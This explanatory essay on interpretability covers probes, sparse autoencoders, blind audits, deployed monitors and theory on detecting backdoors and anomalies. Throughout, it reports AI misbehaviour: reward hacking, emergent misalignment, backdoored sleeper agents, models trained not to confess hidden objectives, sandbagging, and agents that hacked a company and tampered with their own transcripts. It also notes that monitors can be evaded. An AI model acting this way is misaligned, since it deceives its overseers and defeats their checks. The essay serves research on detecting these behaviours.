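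The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters couldn't have solved them by remembering the answers. They had apparently learned something that carried over to other positions. But an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero.

The grandmasters may also have improved because they learned a more general lesson, such as to consider moves that look wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but note that players at this level already look for such moves. A comparison with a second group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle the question, but the researchers made this comparison only for the student network. Some of the final puzzles may also have been easier, which matters because there were so few.

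Better play also doesn't show that anyone can state the concept. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", and Schut and colleagues write that it may not be immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. An examiner who learned a concept this way might recognise it in new cases but be unable to state it as a claim that someone else could check.

### A new word for the concept

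An examiner can also ask a language model what a word means. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to discuss them. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

Neologism learning is a way to make such words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one word to a model's vocabulary, and its vector starts as a copy of the vector for an unrelated word, such as "accurate". Each training example puts the new word in a request, as in "Give me a ___ answer", followed by an answer that displays the concept. Training changes only the new word's vector, so any description the model gives of the word comes from that vector and the model's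 earlier training.

They trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it a dozen open-ended questions about what the word meant. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a definition. They tested the definition by substituting it for the new word in the request and measuring whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

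In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
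| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the definitions worked nearly as well as the words they replaced. The clearest failure was the word for frequent use of "like". Even its 32% may not come from Gemma's ability to describe the concept, because the questions also asked Gemma to answer in the style of the new word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often "like" appeared in the replies.

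A definition can also pass the test without describing the concept well. The definition for wrong answers told Gemma, among other things, to reply with random words or strings of characters. This made the answers wrong, so the definition scored 127%, but a person who read it would expect nonsense rather than ordinary mistakes.

In an earlier experiment, Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word for one-sentence answers, and one of the synonyms Gemma gave for it was "lack". Although this synonym seemed wrong, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about two-thirds of the way to the length of the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this style, Gemma wrote "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only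 synonyms. These synonyms show that a definition can have the right effect on a model even if a person learns almost nothing from it.

These seven concepts already had human names, which made the results easy to judge. A harder case was a new word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than its usual answer, a property with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. The experiment tested only whether the word could control Gemma, which leaves open whether a definition could explain the property to a person.

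An examiner could adapt the method to an unlabelled feature by strengthening the feature, collecting the model's answers and training a new word on them. The answers might share some other property, so the examiner would also need to check that the word activates the feature. It isn't clear how often the model could then define the word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's account of the work, says that researchers have not yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned from examples.

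Other researchers use new words to shape training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a model a word for an unwanted trait, uses the word as the entire system prompt during further training, and removes it before deployment. The method trains the word on questions about the trait as well as on requests, aiming to give the model a fuller understanding of the trait.

### Do different learners reach the same concepts?

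Examiners will rarely need these methods if capable learners tend to arrive at the same concepts as people. AlphaZero is some evidence that they do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from the trained network, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. The rules of chess seem to make some ideas useful to any strong player.

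In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the internal representations of neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. Several groups tested this in 2026, with mixed results.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity between two networks' representations rise with the size of the networks, even when the representations are unrelated. The similarity expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which raises the best match expected by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which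 input in one network corresponded to which in the other, and counted only similarity above the level they found after shuffling.

After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared. Text and image networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but at different distances. This overlap is hard to attribute to chance, because with 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

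Later work looked at why the tests give different results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity also changed the kind of structure they measured, and concludes that relations between items converge more than exact geometry does. Another study found much less overlap between networks' nearest neighbours when it used more inputs, and inferred that networks share only coarse structure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of that drop to the test itself. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so overlap requires the networks to match on finer distinctions.

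Models with similar representations can still reason differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved.

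Mathematics was an exception, with similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must use similar ones, but they note that this explanation needs testing. It may also be too simple, since researchers disagree about whether all networks that learn modular addition use the same method.

The absolute scores should be treated cautiously. In a control test, networks with random weights scored 0.864 against one another, while trained ones scored 0.612, so high similarity can arise without learning. The models' activations also have more dimensions than there were problems, and Gröger and colleagues found inflated scores under that condition. The drop between the earlier and later layers is more informative because the scores for both come from the same models and problems.

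These studies compare models with one another, and two models could share a concept that no person has. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, made a more direct comparison with people by looking for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may encode familiar ones in a form that the detection methods miss. Together with the results for language models, this suggests that an examiner should expect more unfamiliar concepts late in a computation than early on.

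### The alien computer

A parable by the blogger Tsvi describes how bad the problem could be. People find an ancient computer built by aliens whose mathematics, logic and computing developed separately from ours. They can observe its memory, but their ideas about data structures may not fit what they see. The main character doubts that experiments alone would reveal how the computer works. It might be better to think hard about what problems the computer solves and then devise the right abstractions. For AI, this would mean studying our own thinking until we found principles that also apply to other minds.

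*We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* replies that people have already learned such concepts in physics. Particles and time turned out to be very different from what anyone had expected, which physicists discovered mostly by measuring things and repairing theories that didn't quite work. From 1900 to 1925 they used a patchwork of rules about which orbits electrons could occupy. Everyone admitted that it made little sense, but it roughly agreed with experiments, and Heisenberg's quantum mechanics grew out of it. On this view, interpretability researchers can start with rough concepts, because these can lead to better ones.

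Commenters on the post suggested that physics might be an unusually easy case because physicists can collect almost unlimited data and easily check a theory against it. The post's author answered that researchers have even more of both advantages with neural networks, since they can run and alter a network as often as they like. A more serious difficulty is that parts of physics often make sense in isolation, whereas in biology or economics, well-understood parts can combine unpredictably. Neural networks may be more like biology in this respect. The physics example also took 25 years, much longer than an examiner can wait before a company releases a model.

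Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this the "dystopia of future science" but hopes that new tools, perhaps themselves AI, could break the solutions into manageable pieces. Teaching with puzzles may not be enough, because science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle and scientists need to explain their methods to one another.

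Nobody yet knows how common such concepts are. The small share of AlphaZero's candidates that survived the filters can't be used as an estimate, because the filters also removed useless vectors. In a 2023 debate published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked how anyone could discover concepts outside human knowledge, and noted that research on AlphaZero had found none. Schut and colleagues have since answered that doubt by finding good candidates.

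Lucius Bushnaq, the other speaker, accepted that models may have alien concepts but thought people could probably learn them. Bushnaq argued that a network that works well on new data must be running an algorithm much simpler than its weights. Segerie objected that some skills, such as playing chess endgames, may consist largely of memorised cases with no short description. Bushnaq replied that memorised facts are like a database, and that the interesting part is the algorithm that decides when to use them. Even if Bushnaq is right, a short algorithm can be hard to find and can depend on unfamiliar ideas.

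### Testing whether a person has understood

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model could teach a person an unfamiliar concept with examples and quizzes. The person may feel they understand the concept when they don't. One way to check is to have them judge whether it applies to new inputs, such as chess positions, and score how often their judgements match the values calculated from the model.

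The score needs a baseline because if a concept is present in only 5% of cases, someone who always says it is absent will be right 95% of the time. A person could also do well by using a familiar property that usually occurs with the model's concept. The most useful test cases are therefore those where only one of the two is present.

Another test is whether the person can use the concept without help, as the grandmasters did. This is harder than recognising it, because they have to notice when it applies and work out what to do. To separate the effect of learning the concept from that of general practice, a comparison group should spend the same time on other good examples from the same model. Even then, success may reflect a skill that the person can't explain.

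The strictest test is to rebuild the mechanism in ordinary code. In the 2023 debate, Bushnaq said people would know they had understood a language model's algorithms once they could write a decent language model themselves in Python, without training a neural network. Bushnaq thought almost no published work had met this standard, with modular addition as the one probable exception.

Code is precise enough for other people to run and criticise, but it would have to match the model under interventions as well as in its outputs, as causal abstraction requires. The program also has to be short enough to follow, because someone could copy billions of weights into a Python file and reproduce the model perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

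## Searching an unfamiliar computation for harm

Once an examiner can recognise a pattern in a model's activations, they have to determine whether it is part of anything harmful. A pattern is seldom harmful in itself. For example, a model needs some representation of deception both to write a convincing lie and to notice that an email is a scam. The examiner therefore has to check when the pattern is active and what it changes.

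Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended. The researchers looked for internet text that strongly activates the direction, to see what it represents. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast on speed tests but not in normal use. This supports labelling the direction "reward hacking", because the passage is about gaming a measure. But it also means that the direction could be active when a model is only summarising an article about cheating.

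One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the pattern is active while the model reads about someone else's cheating or while it chooses its own next step. Another is to suppress the pattern and see what the model does. A model that was about to cheat might then do the task properly, while a model that was checking homework for plagiarism might miss it.

Harmless parts can also combine into harmful behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Representing where a user works is harmless, and so is praise, but the connection between them is a problem that an examiner could miss by inspecting one unit at a time.

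### A probe for a known harm

An examiner who has examples of a harm can train a probe to detect it. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

If the harm is rare, most of the alarms will be false even when the probe is very accurate. Suppose a probe detects 99% of harmful cases, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and checks ten million cases, of which one in 100,000 is harmful:

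| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 99,999 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms, about one in a thousand, are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. To confirm a rate that low, by the rule of three, the examiner would need to test about 300,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm.

The same probe's alarms would be much more reliable for a common problem. Goodfire's researchers tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. If half of all cases were harmful, 99% of the probe's alarms would be real.

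For rare harms, a second check can examine the cases that the probe flags. If this check has the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes are unrelated, it will keep 98 of the real cases and about 1,000 of the false ones, so about one alarm in 11 will be real. A third such check will leave 97 real cases and about ten false ones. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, an article about fraud could mislead two probes in the same way. A second check is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the model's actions.

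Anthropic has published figures for a misuse monitor it already uses, which relies on Claude's own assessments rather than an activation probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Claude to assess the safety of each conversation just after it responds. Claude names the kind of harm, if any, gives the case a priority for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

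A 1% false alarm rate still means about 100,000 false alarms in ten million mostly harmless conversations, so the priority scores matter a great deal. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss. The classifiers do miss some harm. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

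### Why a probe can miss a new harm

A probe learns only what separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and every harmful example raises the first. The probe will give weight to that number, but nothing in its training data would lead it to give weight to the second. If a new kind of harm raises only the second number, the probe's score won't change, however large the increase. The probe may also have learned something incidental. If all the harmful examples came from fiction, it might partly be detecting fiction.

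Probes can generalise further than this suggests. Goodfire found its direction using simple, artificial code examples, and the company, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that its probes work well beyond their training data. They also caught reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. But these were new cases of a harm the researchers already had in mind. It is less clear that a probe for cheating would respond to a harm that involves no idea of cheating, or to one that the model represents through a concept people lack.

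An examiner could instead flag every unusual activation, which requires no examples of harm, but much of what is unusual is harmless.

A probe that correctly detects a harm may not show how to stop it. Anthropic published a probe, built from six questions, for detecting "sleeper agents", which are models with a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether pushing the activations of 16 such models along a direction built from the same questions would switch off their backdoors. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger.

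### Comparing a model before and after training

An examiner may also be able to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. This can reveal a cause that nobody thought to train a probe for.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave much more widely. Other researchers had discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on specialised examples) to write insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team's paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on bad advice in many fields has the same effect. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money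 quickly.

They looked for the cause in several steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to measure how much each feature's average activation had increased, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They strengthened each candidate in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers, while limiting incoherent answers to 10%.
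4. They weakened these ten features in the fine-tuned models, which reduced the misalignment.
5. They read the passages that activated each feature most and gave it a description.

The second step shows only that training changed a feature, while the third and fourth show that changing the feature alters the behaviour, in both directions. The feature with the strongest effect represented what Wang and colleagues call a "toxic persona". Training on bad advice about cars had apparently strengthened a general character who gives bad advice.

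Such a character also appeared in the chains of thought of some of OpenAI's reasoning models. For example, one model's chain of thought included the phrase "bad boy persona" after training that rewarded insecure code. The explanation therefore doesn't depend only on feature labels.

The toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. They could distinguish these models from the aligned ones by the feature's average increase in activation, even with a single prompt. In some cases the activation rose before tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning. Training on only about 200 good examples removed the misalignment from a model that had learned to write insecure code.

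Later work helps explain why such a narrow habit spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful training and compared their effects with those of random directions. The harmful training seems to draw on a character the model can already represent.

A before-and-after comparison also picks up many harmless changes. A model trained on bad medical advice will probably represent medicine differently, whether or not it has become malicious. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by training a second model on good data from the same field. Changes caused by the field itself should appear in both models and cancel out. The method takes the 200 features that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each field, then prioritizes those that appear in several fields.

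Wang and colleagues' procedure requires a behaviour that the examiner can already recognise and prompts that elicit it. They could use it because they knew their models were misaligned and had defined misalignment as malicious intent towards people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. A desire for more power alone did not count. An examiner can use the method to explain a harm that someone has noticed, but it wouldn't find a secret that none of the 44 prompts brought out.

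The procedure can also find only what the autoencoder can represent. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on text from GPT-4o's original training, assuming that the important concepts form then. That assumption seems to have held for the persona features, but a concept that first formed during fine-tuning might have no feature of its own.

Another weakness is that the features that change most aren't always the ones that cause a bad answer. OpenAI's follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), instead selects features by attribution, which estimates how much each one contributes to an output.

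### Comparing neurons

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is simpler using the model's own neurons, because no one has to train an autoencoder. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps the same neurons, so an examiner can compare each neuron with its earlier version.

Shone and Dunlap did this for open models with three kinds of implanted behaviour: backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. They identified neurons behind each behaviour and used the changes in them to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. This could help greatly with backdoors, since the examiner doesn't have to guess the trigger first. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, which fits the finding about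 pre-existing personas.

The comparison also exposed a problem with "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning for a cybersecurity benchmark. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could do badly on the benchmark and still contain the facts. The methods that generalised seemed to work somewhat like backdoors.

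Neurons can serve as detectors too. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, based on the text that activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. An examiner with too few examples to train a probe could start with them. They share the weakness described above, because a neuron that detects harmful text may be active whether the model is writing the text or warning someone about it.

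All these comparisons need a suitable earlier version of the model. A company can save copies throughout training, but an outside examiner may have only the finished model. If a harmful tendency developed gradually from the start of training, there may be no earlier version without it to use for comparison.

### Blind audits

A blind audit tests whether examiners can find a hidden behaviour when they don't know what it is. The organisers implant the behaviour, so they know whether the examiners were right.

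The best-known example is Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which four teams investigated a model that had secretly learned to exploit the biases of reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the teams found this hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and their tools included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. Anthropic later used the same kind of hidden objective to test natural language autoencoders.

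This result shows that people can find a hidden objective with enough access. It doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. AuditBench therefore uses AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

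The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Each model went through 16 audits with each tool. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
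| A second model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of many answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce unusual kinds of text, which may reveal something it has learned to hide in ordinary answers. None of the three looks inside the model. For example, when models that favoured Anthropic researchers were made to write the user's side of a conversation, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the models treated such users, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. None of the tools that read activations helped find it.

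Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by about four percentage points.

**Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering did more harm, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agents after false leads. The autoencoder was more useful with a model biased against AI regulation. Its features for regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy,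 and successes rose from one to eight out of 16.

These results depend partly on the agent. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and in two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own text openings, it didn't use the tool at all. A stronger agent might get more out of the same autoencoder. But the agent gets ten guesses, which makes success easier than in a real audit, where nobody would confirm which guess was right. Every model in the benchmark also has an implanted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. If harmful models are rare, this false-positive rate matters as much as it does for a probe.

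*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a newer method on a smaller set of models. It started with 13 AuditBench models and kept only those that clearly showed their behaviour. A model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and the evidence had to show a rate at least 20 percentage points above that of the original model, Qwen3-14B. Seven models passed, and the method worked on all seven. The researchers set these criteria in advance, which makes the result more credible, but the test doesn't show how well the method would work on weaker or rarer behaviours.

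Prompting also has limits that AuditBench doesn't test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another audit, in which the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose may produce the same output as one that doesn't know the right answer.

### Do implanted behaviours resemble unplanned ones?

The audits are useful only if implanted behaviours are about as hard to find as those that arise by accident. Implanted ones may be easier to find, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave an obvious trace throughout the model's activations.

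*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers implanted each quirk in small models with about a billion parameters, using seven training methods. One method was meant to be more realistic. The researchers mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's normal training, as if the original data had contained it, instead of adding it at the end.

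They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirk with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The results varied greatly with the training method, even though the models behaved alike. The realistic method often produced models that were harder to interpret than models trained with the other methods.

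Distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers, generally made the quirk much harder still to find. A tool tested only on behaviours implanted in one way could therefore seem to work well but fail on the same behaviours learned in another way. The experiments used very small models and harmless quirks, so they don't show how large the difference would be in a leading model.

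Emergent misalignment falls between implanted and unplanned behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained the model on bad advice about cars, but it also recommended robbing banks, which nobody had taught it to do. OpenAI found a cause for this wider behaviour in its comparison, which is encouraging, though the researchers already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain.

Interpretability tools have also worked on behaviour that nobody implanted. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders helped trace the model's unexpected answers in Russian to faulty training examples. Goodfire's probes detected reward hacking that open models had picked up in normal training. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because no one knows how many unplanned behaviours the examiners missed.

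### Monitors in use

Companies now run some of these methods on deployed models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI in layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This order makes sense given the base rates, because probes take little enough compute to run on a great deal of activity, and the slower checks can remove many of their false alarms.

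Monitors that read activations also provide some protection if the written record is unreliable. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire reports that models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Such investigations also involve too many transcripts to read them all. Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million, and a check with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag up to 4.8 million of them.

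Features from sparse autoencoders can help with this search. Anthropic typically starts with transcripts of a model behaving badly and identifies features that matter in them, which it can then use as probes on other transcripts. But even a short transcript can contain thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme therefore trained an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole message.

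In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the new one's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the new features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But they were less useful for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses detail. Averaging might also hide a brief harmful step in a long message.

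Training a model on a monitor's alarms risks teaching it to evade detection, as does training it on how its written reasoning looks. OpenAI says it is working on how to monitor models without encouraging evasion.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, so they supplement monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning.

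## Whether harmless and harmful computations can always be told apart

Audits and monitors catch some harmful computations and miss others. Better tools might catch the rest, or there might be some that no tool could catch. Suppose an examiner can read every weight and activation in a model and run the model on any input. The model then processes a new input using an activation pattern nobody has seen before. Is there a procedure, fast enough to use, that can always determine whether the pattern is harmful without anyone having to understand it first?

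Nobody knows. Much of the work on this question comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies it mainly through theory.

### Two reporters with the same training record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that controls the equipment in a vault holding a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera, which would produce a video that looks the same.

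The AI's predictor presumably represents the difference, because it has to predict that someone will tamper with the camera in order to predict what the camera will show. People could train a "reporter", an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. But they can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

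| Is the diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| It is there, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| It is gone, and the video shows an empty vault | No | No |
| It is gone, but the video shows it | No | Yes |

The training data can't include the last case if the tampering is good enough to fool the labellers. Training therefore doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. Activation oracles have a similar weakness.

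### Checking for the normal reason

In 2022 Christiano proposed another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The examiner finds an explanation for the model's good behaviour on trusted inputs, then checks whether that explanation still holds on each new input. In the trusted cases, the predicted picture of the diamond stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a thief swaps in a glass copy between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason, and the examiner can flag this case without knowing what that reason is.

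A real model would behave well for many reasons, and some trusted inputs might contain unnoticed tampering. Christiano therefore suggests choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad reason. The method flags a new input if the examiner could leave out the reason for the model's behavior on it and still explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases.

Suppose that in 95% of trusted cases the diamond stayed visible because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% because the lock held, and in 0.1% because an alarm scared off the thief. With ε at 1%, the examiner can leave out the alarm and still explain 99.9% of the cases. The method will then flag every case where the alarm saves the diamond, although this is harmless and has happened before.

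Harmless and harmful computations are harder to tell apart when the AI solves a problem in a new way. Suppose the trusted data contain no robberies, and the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In one robbery, the AI drops a steel shutter it has never used before, and the thief leaves with nothing. In another, the thief takes the diamond, plays a recording to the camera and puts a weight on the plate.

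| Event | Cause of the camera's picture | Cause of the plate's reading | Matches the full normal explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| The shutter stops the thief | Diamond | Diamond | No, because a new defence kept it there |
| The thief tampers with both sensors | Recording | Weight | No |

The simple method flags both robberies. But after the shutter drops, the two sensors still agree because the diamond is there, as in the trusted cases, whereas after the tampering they agree because the thief arranged it. Christiano suggests that the examiner allow new reasons for why the diamond is safe, but require the usual explanation for why the sensors agree. This should clear the shutter case and still flag the tampering.

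A check for abnormal computation could still flag something harmless. Suppose an AI guarding a diamond moved it to a safe and left a decoy on the plate to fool a thief. The sensor readings would agree, but for an abnormal reason. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the owner would approve, which the examiner can't determine from the model alone.

There is also no agreed definition of "explanation" that would let anyone run this method on a large model. Researchers have tested simpler detectors, which look for activations that differ from those on trusted inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that these separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks. It concludes that they may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones. As with probes, false alarms would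 be a problem when harm is rare.

### When detection is feasible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain training methods, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

That theorem concerns an examiner who has to judge the model by itself. A monitor has an easier task, because it sees the input that sets off the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the monitor's task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

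1. An attacker chooses an original function from an agreed class.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but it may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

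The defender can do better than guessing only if the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on a single input and use either one as the original. Nothing inside the functions would show which one was harmful, even to a defender with unlimited computing power. Detecting harm therefore requires some information from outside the computation, such as a set of trusted inputs or a limit on what the attacker can do.

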